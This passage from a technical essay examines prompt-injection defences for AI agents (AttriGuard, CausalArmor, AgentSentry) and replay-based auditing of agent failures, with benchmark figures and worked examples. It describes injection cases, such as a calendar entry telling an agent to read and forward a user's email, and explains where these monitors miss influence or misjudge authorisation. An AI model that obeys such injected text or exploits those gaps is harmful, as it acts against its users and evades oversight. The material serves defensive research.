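AttriGuard can't compare p(c) with p₀(c), so it reruns the decision once on the reworded context and checks whether the proposed call appears again. The call fails if the rerun doesn't use the same tool. It passes if the standardised arguments match exactly. Otherwise, another language model reads the user's task and both versions of the call, and decides whether the proposed one is consistent with the task. When He and colleagues required exact matches, the agent completed 64.71% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.59%, because harmless differences in wording caused false alarms.

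If the model samples in the usual way, a single rerun is a poor substitute for the control effect, because the proposed call reappears with probability p₀(c), whatever p(c) was. In the courier example, courier A had a probability of 0.4 with and without the review page, so the control effect is zero. A booking of A would still fail the rerun test 60% of the time.

He and colleagues reduce this problem by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable token, so the test compares the most probable output from each distribution instead of the distributions themselves. Suppose a single token decides between the agent's only two options. If the probability of the proposed call falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the result changes, although the control effect is only 0.04. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the result stays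 the same, although the control effect is 0.49. The test can therefore block a call that the material barely affected and pass one that it affected much more.

AgentSentry has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues define its scores as differences between the rates at which an action reappears over several reruns, but their experiments use one deterministic rerun for each version, so every score is −1, 0 or 1.

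### What fixed earlier steps leave untested

All three defences keep the agent's earlier steps when they test a new one. AttriGuard repeats the agent's recorded actions and intermediate text word for word and changes only the tool results. This is teacher-forced replay, so it measures only a direct effect.

In the plug-in example, a check just before the removal would find no influence from the forum post, because the agent had already written its note. AttriGuard checks only tool calls, so a note in the agent's ordinary text enters the record unchecked. If the agent had saved the note with a tool, AttriGuard would have checked that call when the agent proposed it.

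He and colleagues keep the earlier steps because a rerun that develops freely soon diverges from the original for harmless reasons. The agent may look up two facts in a different order, or combine two calls into one step. Suppose two runs without any injected text have a 90% chance of choosing the same action at each step, provided they have matched so far. They have only a 35% chance of still matching after ten steps, so a gate that compared freely developing runs would block many legitimate actions. It would also need tool results for actions nobody had carried out.

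Even with the earlier steps fixed, false alarms accumulate over a long task. If each legitimate call has a 2% chance of failing the test, about 30% of tasks with 18 calls will have at least one false alarm. He et al. saw a similar effect with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on travel tasks that needed up to 18 calls. The defence reduced the completion rate on ordinary tasks by roughly 20%, which they attribute to the model's less stable behaviour over long sequences.

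AgentSentry partly makes up for testing one step at a time by tracking two of its scores over three successive tool results. One measures how far the proposed action depends on the user's request, and the other how far the action named in answer to the probe depends on the suspicious passages. The program fits a straight line to each series and calculates

risk = ½ · (rate of fall in the first + rate of rise in the second)

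where a change in the opposite direction counts as zero. It raises an alarm if the risk reaches 0.25 and the second score was positive at some point in the three steps. If the first score falls from 1 to 0 over the three steps, its slope is −0.5, which is just enough. The program also raises an alarm if the agent proposes an action that a recent probe had already revealed.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a lunch appointment, and a calendar entry contains hidden instructions to read and forward the user's email. The probe reveals the instructions at the first step. But the agent's first two actions, looking up a contact and creating the event, stay the same when the program removes the instructions, so the program raises no alarm. At the third step, the agent proposes reading the unread emails. It doesn't propose this when the instructions are removed, so the program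 withholds the action.

They also ran 96 attacked tasks in which the injected text took effect over longer stretches. With tracking, 11 of the attacks succeeded. In half of the tasks, the agent was supposed to send a message to the right person but could gather material the user hadn't asked for along the way. Tracking reduced the number of successful attacks in these 48 tasks from 43 to 7. So tracking can reveal a gradual change that no single check would catch. But it still combines three direct effects, because the program never reruns the earlier steps without the injected text.

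### Influence is not authorisation

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to pay yesterday's invoice, and the agent proposes the right payment with probability 0.8. Deleting the user's request lowers the probability to 0.04. Deleting the invoice instead lowers it to 0.0008, because the agent would have to guess the account number. The leave-one-out scores are then log(0.8/0.04), or 3.0, for the request and log(0.8/0.0008), or 6.9, for the invoice. CausalArmor's rule flags the invoice, although the user asked for exactly this payment. The invoice did have more influence by this measure, but influence is the wrong measure of whether the user authorised the payment.

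Ahad, Hossain and colleagues tested this in *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) with 24 matched cases, such as transferring money to Alice. In one version of each case, the user's request included a value the agent needed, such as Alice's account number. In the other, a legitimate tool returned the same value. The action, its intended effect and the user's permission stayed the same. CausalArmor's code was not available, so they used its published description to reconstruct its comparison between the request and the tool results.

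Moving the value from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, whether Llama or Gemma computed the scores. At τ = 0, the move changed the decision from "allow" to "flag" in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma. The moved value accounted for nearly all of the shift, so the scores correctly reflected where the information came from.

They then compared this with a change that did remove authorisation, such as sending the money to Mallory instead of Alice. The unauthorised actions looked more like attacks on average, so the scores contain useful information. But the harmless change of source usually moved the score further than the unauthorised change did, in 23 of 24 cases with Llama and 14 of 24 with Gemma. No threshold separated the two kinds of action well. A threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions flagged only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones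 with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard itself on the matched actions, 240 times for each kind. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 36.3 percentage points lower for unauthorised actions to 14.6 points higher, so the test doesn't show which kind AttriGuard blocks more often. The model that reviews inexact matches blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 66% of the authorised ones. But it reviewed fewer unauthorised actions, because more of them had matched exactly and passed without review.

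The problem is most obvious when the user delegates the decision. If someone asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, the file is supposed to determine what the agent does. He et al. exclude such tasks from their tests and acknowledge that causal attribution can't verify whether the file is genuine. Many everyday requests delegate only part of the decision, with the user choosing the type of action and a document supplying the details.

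### After a block

When AttriGuard blocks a call, it returns an empty result and a warning that tells the agent to continue with the user's task. The agent's main context still contains the original tool results, including any injected text, because the program uses the reworded versions only for testing. In the notation for an agent's context, the next one is

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, blocked call, empty result and warning)

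After a block, the agent chooses its next action having read the suspicious material, its own rejected proposal and a new piece of text, so it isn't in the baseline context. The check didn't measure the agent's behaviour in this new context either, and we can't infer from its result what the agent will do next.

Using the reworded results for everything would avoid this problem. But He and colleagues found that this reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 70.59% to 61.76%, because the rewording loses details the agent needs. CausalArmor and AgentSentry clean only the suspicious text, then let the agent choose again. CausalArmor also replaces the agent's later reasoning with a placeholder, since that reasoning may repeat the injected instructions. Without this replacement, the average rate of successful attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

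After a check blocks an action, what the agent does next can matter as much as the block. Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard from start to finish on 14 tasks, five times in each condition. When the context contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defence and 2.9% with it. The interval for this reduction, 4.3 to 42.9 percentage points, is wide but excludes zero.

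This result is compatible with the block rates in the matched test, where the researchers supplied the actions and counted how many AttriGuard stopped. In the live runs, the agent chose its own actions and could recover after a block. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. But AttriGuard also blocked nine authorised proposals, and in all nine cases the user did not get the intended outcome.

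Overall, the runs with a conflicting instruction achieved the authorised outcome 47 times out of 70 with the defence and 38 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With no added instruction, the counts were 35 with the defence and 41 without. Ahad and colleagues also found that, in the version they tested, an intervention could affect whether a later call received the usual check.

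Zhang and colleagues more directly measured the value of continuing a run. On 560 attacked office tasks, no attack succeeded whether AgentSentry cleaned the context and continued or stopped the run. The agent completed 92.3% of the users' tasks when the run continued and 55.4% when it was stopped.

### Useful results and guarantees

Benchmark results are good evidence that these defences are useful. On the AgentDojo benchmark of injection attacks, He and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against AttriGuard in 882 cases with any of four standard attack texts. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 67% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 58% without it, while one based on Llama 3.3 70B completed 54% with it and 60% without. Runs took about three times as long with the defence. On a different benchmark, Kim and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks on a Gemini 3 Pro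 agent from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%.

These figures depend heavily on the setup. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same defences with other models and a newer version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 1.5–7.3% against AttriGuard and about 12–13% against CausalArmor. AttriGuard intervened in 21–26% of ordinary tasks and CausalArmor in 45–66%. AgentSentry intervened in 2–5% and allowed no successful attacks, but its own designers ran this comparison.

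None of these results certifies an individual action. If a proposed call reappears in one random rerun, we can be 95% confident only that its probability in the baseline is at least 5%. If it reappears in ten out of ten, the lower limit rises to 74%. If we also know that the call had a probability of 0.9 in the real context, the bounds on the probability of necessity limit the chance that it would not have occurred in the baseline to (1 − 0.74)/0.9, or 29%, under any coupling. A gate could certify this much with ten reruns, but only for the chosen rewording and the recorded earlier steps. The reruns wouldn't establish that the user had authorised the call.

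Kim and colleagues prove a bound for complete runs of CausalArmor. If a run has T steps and m possible malicious actions, then

P(a malicious action occurs) ≤ T · m · e^−(β + γ)

Here β measures how strongly the agent prefers the user's intended action once the suspicious text is removed, as the smallest difference in log-probability between that action and any malicious one at any step. γ is the least amount by which the cleaned text favours the intended action over a malicious one. With 50 steps and five malicious actions, the bound is 1.1% if β + γ is 10. If β + γ is 5, the formula gives 1.7, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

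The theorem assumes that both terms are positive, but nobody has measured them for every step and every malicious action. Kim and colleagues cite as evidence how well agents complete ordinary tasks and how the scores change after cleaning. This evidence makes the assumptions plausible in typical cases, but the theorem requires them to hold in the worst case. Kim and colleagues warn against relying on CausalArmor as the only protection.

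Large tests have a similar limit. AgentSentry allowed no successful attacks in 949 cases with each of three models, but Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Their 95% interval goes up to 0.39%, or 390 successes in 100,000 attacks, and it applies only to similar attacks on the same model versions. Noninterference, by contrast, holds whatever the untrusted text contains, because a program enforces it through labels.

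A check before each action can certify simpler facts without estimating influence. For example, a program that checks each payment against the supplier list can guarantee that the agent pays only listed accounts, as long as nobody has tampered with the list and the agent has no other way to pay. Ahad and colleagues recommend checking authority separately from influence. AgentSentry already does some of this after an alarm, when it allows an action only if policy permits it and the user's request or other accepted evidence supports its sensitive details. The company can't learn from such rules why the agent chose a particular supplier, and the rules will be wrong if the company has misstated what it authorised.

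## What replay after the run can certify

Unlike a gate, an auditor knows how the run ended. If someone can restore the environment, the auditor can also restart the agent at any step, as often as the budget allows. But the log contains only one branch, and reruns without the suspicious item are new random draws. As with the courier booking, they don't show how this particular run would have gone without that item.

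Hindsight may help less than expected. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulated the back office of an online shop and collected 62 runs in which an agent consistently failed its task. A second model could replace one action, after which the original agent continued alone. Given the whole run and told that it had failed, GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points. Given the same runs as they happened, without the outcome, it raised the rate by 30.6 points. Three other models tested in both ways showed no clear difference.

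### Restarting from one step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program that looks for the step that caused a failure. It restores what the agent had read just before a step, makes one change and lets the agent continue. It offers five changes:

- draw the action again from the same policy
- force a particular action
- replace the tool's result
- edit the history the agent sees
- let a different model take over from that step.

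The program repeats each test many times and reports how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval. To score a step, it uses the first kind of change. It keeps all earlier actions as recorded, draws the step again, and compares the new outcomes with the recorded one.

Drawing one step again also redraws every later step, so an irrelevant step can appear to have an effect. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up an order at step 1, decides at step 2 whether to give an undeserved refund, and writes a polite message at step 3. It gives the refund with probability 0.3, and it did so in the recorded run. Restarting at step 2 lowers the probability of a refund from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Restarting at step 1 has the same effect, even though the lookup is irrelevant to the refund, because the agent makes the refund decision again. Restarting at step 3 leaves the probability at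 1.

Shah handles this with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. In the example, this is step 2, the last point at which a new decision could have avoided the refund.

The step the rule selects can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose that at step 3 the agent has a 2% chance of noticing its mistake and cancelling the refund. With 20 reruns, the interval for step 3 will usually include zero, and the rule selects step 2. With 1,000 reruns, the agent cancels the refund in about 20 of them, the interval excludes zero, and the rule selects step 3.

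Redrawing also measures how variable the agent is at a step, not how much an item influenced it. If an injected instruction makes the agent give the refund with probability 0.999, nearly every redraw after the agent has read the instruction will repeat the refund. Those later steps will then show almost no effect, even though the instruction had a very large one. To measure the instruction's effect, the auditor has to replace the tool result or edit the history.

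### Two decisive steps

The point-of-commitment rule identifies only one step, which is a problem if a run has two decisive ones. Suppose an agent can copy a customer list to a shared folder at step 2 and can send an outsider a link to that folder at step 5. It does each with probability 0.3, independently, and the list leaks only if it does both. In a second case, the agent can email the list to the outsider at either step, again with probability 0.3 each time, and one email is enough to leak it. In the recorded run of each case, the agent took the harmful action at both steps.

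| | Leak needs both steps | Either step is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a leak after restarting at step 2 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Probability of a leak after restarting at step 5 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Effect of step 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Effect of step 5 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Step that the rule names | 5 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each step | 0.455 | 0.245 |

When the leak needs both steps, blocking either action would have prevented it, but the rule names only step 5. When either step is enough, the rule names step 2, but blocking only the email at step 2 would not have prevented the leak if the agent still sent the email at step 5, as it did in the recorded run.

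The effects in the first column also add up to 1.61, more than the total reduction of 0.91, because the effect of step 2 already includes redrawing step 5. Shah therefore calculates Shapley values, as others do for context items. Here the program holds some steps at their recorded actions, redraws the rest, and averages each step's contribution over the possible combinations. As with the invoice and the contract, the company can't tell from the equal shares whether it has to block one action or two. The calculation also requires combinations the agent might rarely produce, such as sending a link to a folder where it never put the list.

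Shah tested the program only on synthetic models with known answers. In a three-step model, the rule found the one decisive step. Another model added an irrelevant third step to the structure in the first column of the table. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44, 0.45 and approximately zero, and their sum was 0.909 against a true value of 0.91. These tests show that the estimates are accurate when the model of the run is correct. They provide little evidence about real agents, because real agents' steps are rarely independent and they can use tools with irreversible effects, which Shah explicitly excludes.

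### Reruns with nothing changed

Auditors tend to choose runs that went wrong, so reruns will often go better even if nothing changes. Canale and Soulis allow for this with a placebo. They restore the run to the same point, repeat the agent's original action and let the run continue. A repair's score is the success rate after the replacement action minus the success rate after the original one. When they repeated the original action at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, an auditor could have credited these recoveries to a repair.

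Unchanged reruns can also reveal faults in the replay itself. A language model stores intermediate results as it generates text, and replay methods commonly discard them and feed the saved text to the model again. The computer may then add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different sum because of rounding, which can change a later token.

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much this matters in three small models solving school maths problems. At tokens where the model had a close alternative, Matteson estimated the chosen token's credit, which is the success rate after that token minus the success rate after the alternative. Matteson ran three passes with the same random seeds. Two resumed from the stored results, and one fed the text in again.

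The two identical passes disagreed about whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 9–23% of the cases where at least one pass gave a nonzero estimate. Feeding the text in again raised the disagreement by 14–28 percentage points, including from 15.1% to 33.8% in the main test. Most of these changes were between zero and a nonzero value, and at most 6.2% of the estimates switched between positive and negative. All the disagreement disappeared when Matteson used software that fixes the order of the calculations.

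The errors averaged out to about zero, so they are a minor problem for a study that averages over thousands of decisions, but a more serious one for an auditor who wants to know whether one decision in one run mattered. These were close decisions by small models, though, so the rates may differ for an agent's tool calls.

A restored environment can also fail to match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, 2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the model with a fixed program, so any differences had to come from the environment. Five restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out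 the position in the random number sequence, and adding it removed the differences.

An auditor who compared only the copies would therefore have concluded that the replay was exact. Comparing final outcomes would not have helped either, because they were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that anyone who attributes a failure to an agent's history publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. They note that Causal Agent Replay proposes a similar measure but reports no figure for it.

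A claim about the same sequence of events requires a replay that matches the original step by step, but a claim about probabilities only requires restored and original runs to have the same distribution of outcomes. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) achieved exact replay for 80 of 111 recorded coding runs. The study excluded the others because they printed values that change each time, such as random tokens, but an auditor investigating a particular incident can't exclude the run in which it happened.

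### Recorded steps after a change

To avoid the expense of rerunning an agent, one can change a single step and take the later steps from the log. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tests how well this works when a different model takes over partway through a run. The runs came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs, and used a small and a larger version of the Qwen3 model. At 30% and 70% of the way through each run, Gonuguntla rebuilt the environment and continued once with the other model and once with the same one. The table shows how much of the remaining log each continuation matched before its first different action.

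| Original model and restart point | Same model continues | Other model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, early | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Small model, late | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Larger model, early | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Larger model, late | 85.8% | 39.4% |

After an early switch, someone who relied on the log would therefore judge 92–97% of the later decisions in situations that never occurred. Some of this divergence from the log would have happened without a switch, since even at temperature zero the small model departed from its own log in more than 90% of the control runs.

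Gonuguntla also used the new model's own recorded run on the same bug to predict the result of each switch. These predictions missed all three successes and included two successes that didn't happen. Both models solved very few bugs, so this is weak evidence about how often such predictions fail.

Deleting an email is a less drastic change than replacing the model, so a run might stay close to its log for longer afterward. But an auditor can still make the same mistake by deleting the forum post and then counting how many of the recorded later actions look harmful, because the agent might not have taken those actions without the post. Teacher-forced replay avoids this mistake if the auditor uses it only to measure the direct effect on one decision.

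### How many reruns are enough

Suppose a harmful action doesn't occur in any of 100 reruns. If its true probability were 3% per run, it would still be absent from about 5% of such tests (0.97¹⁰⁰). So the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 3%. After n reruns with no occurrence, this upper bound is roughly 3/n.

Comparing two rates takes more runs. Let p be the probability of the action with the item and q the probability without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs approximately

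n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs in each arm, meaning n with the item and n without it.

| Probabilities to tell apart | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 50% and 15% | 24 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

The first row matches the forum post's total effect on removing the plug-in, which an auditor could detect in an afternoon. Effects on rare actions are much harder to detect, and these actions are often the ones that worry people most. Testing many items also requires more runs. With 50 items and a 5% significance level, two or three will appear to matter by chance alone. Correcting for this raises the number of runs needed to distinguish 2% from 1% to about 5,000 per arm, or about 250,000 in all.

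More reruns give better estimates of p and q, but they don't determine the coupling. If the probabilities are exactly 2% and 1%, the bounds on the probability of necessity are 50% and 100%, and no number of reruns will narrow them. As with the approval request, the bounds can be much tighter for a common action. If p is 0.9 and the action doesn't occur in any of 100 reruns without the item, q is probably below 3%, and the probability of necessity is then at least about 97%.

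### Benchmarks with one right answer

Many researchers test attribution methods against human labels, which often allow only one source or one decisive step. Liu and colleagues gave each question in their benchmark of auditing questions exactly one annotated source to make scoring unambiguous. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions, in every case because another source was also plausible. They then discussed each flagged question and recorded a single agreed answer.

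*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* also requires one primary cause per run, on the grounds that annotators would be less consistent if they had to list several. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, three annotators discussed each case until they all agreed on one step. Their agreement shows that people could settle on an answer, but another answer might have been just as good. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the annotators' differing labels because experts can reasonably disagree.

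In the payment example, the invoice and the contract each gave the account number, but a benchmark with one label can label only one of them. A method that correctly found no effect from deleting either document alone would get no credit, while a method that always picked the invoice might get full credit.

Two methods tested in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, leave-one-out and the incremental method, show how much the score can depend on the kind of behaviour. The incremental method adds the parts of the run in order and records how much each one raises the probability of the behaviour. The table shows how often each method ranked the annotated cause first.

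| Behaviour | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 37.2% | 62.1% |
| Unsafe action | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| Refusing an unsafe request | 69.7% | 15.4% |

Both methods measure real changes in probability, but they use different baseline contexts. A higher score means that, for that kind of behaviour, the method's baseline better fits the annotators' idea of a cause. It doesn't mean that the method measures influence more accurately.

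Some labels can also be guessed without understanding the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of failures in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, had a decisive step that replay could verify. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%. Where the share was low, the label nearly always marked the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that names the last step was almost always right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a dataset in which researchers had inserted errors into successful runs. Choosing the last step with written reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, because the insertion left no reasoning after the error.

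Canale and Soulis scored a diagnosis by whether it repaired the run, which requires no labels. They also scored 13 models by how often each chose the step that most of the others chose. GPT-6 Astra came first by that measure but eighth by repairs. The ranking by repairs is uncertain, because none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

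In one of Canale and Soulis's failed runs, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Replacing the email at step 43 led to success in five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five for the placebo. Looking up an order at step 34 led to success in three out of five, compared with none for the placebo. The second result could be due to chance, but if both repairs work, a benchmark that accepts only one step will mark a useful diagnosis as wrong. Canale and Soulis also acknowledge that a successful repair doesn't have to be at the step where the trouble began.

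### What an auditor can report

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) use replay to train agents that answer questions by searching documents. At a saved decision, they run both the agent's action and an alternative, and let the same policy finish each branch. They call the difference in final scores "a comparison rather than a verdict", because it depends on the alternative and on the policy that completed the run.

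An auditor's findings depend on the same kinds of choices. Suppose an auditor restarts the website agent 200 times from just after it read the forum post, and 200 times from the same point with the post deleted. The agent removes the plug-in in 100 of the first set of runs and 30 of the second. The auditor can report that deleting the post at that point and resampling everything afterwards lowered the probability of removal by 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 26 to 44. The report should also give the model version, the sampling settings, the source of the tool results and how closely unchanged reruns matched the log. Someone else could then repeat the test, and any difference in their result would be due to chance or a mistake.

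The auditor can't conclude from this that the post caused the recorded removal. If the estimates are right, between 70% and 100% of the removals in runs with the post would not have happened without it, and the reruns don't show whether the recorded removal was one of them. That range may be enough for a court that asks only whether the removal would more likely than not have been avoided without the post. But if deleting the post had lowered the probability of removal only from 0.50 to 0.40, the range would have been 20% to 100%, and the court could not have used more reruns to find out whether the true share was above half.
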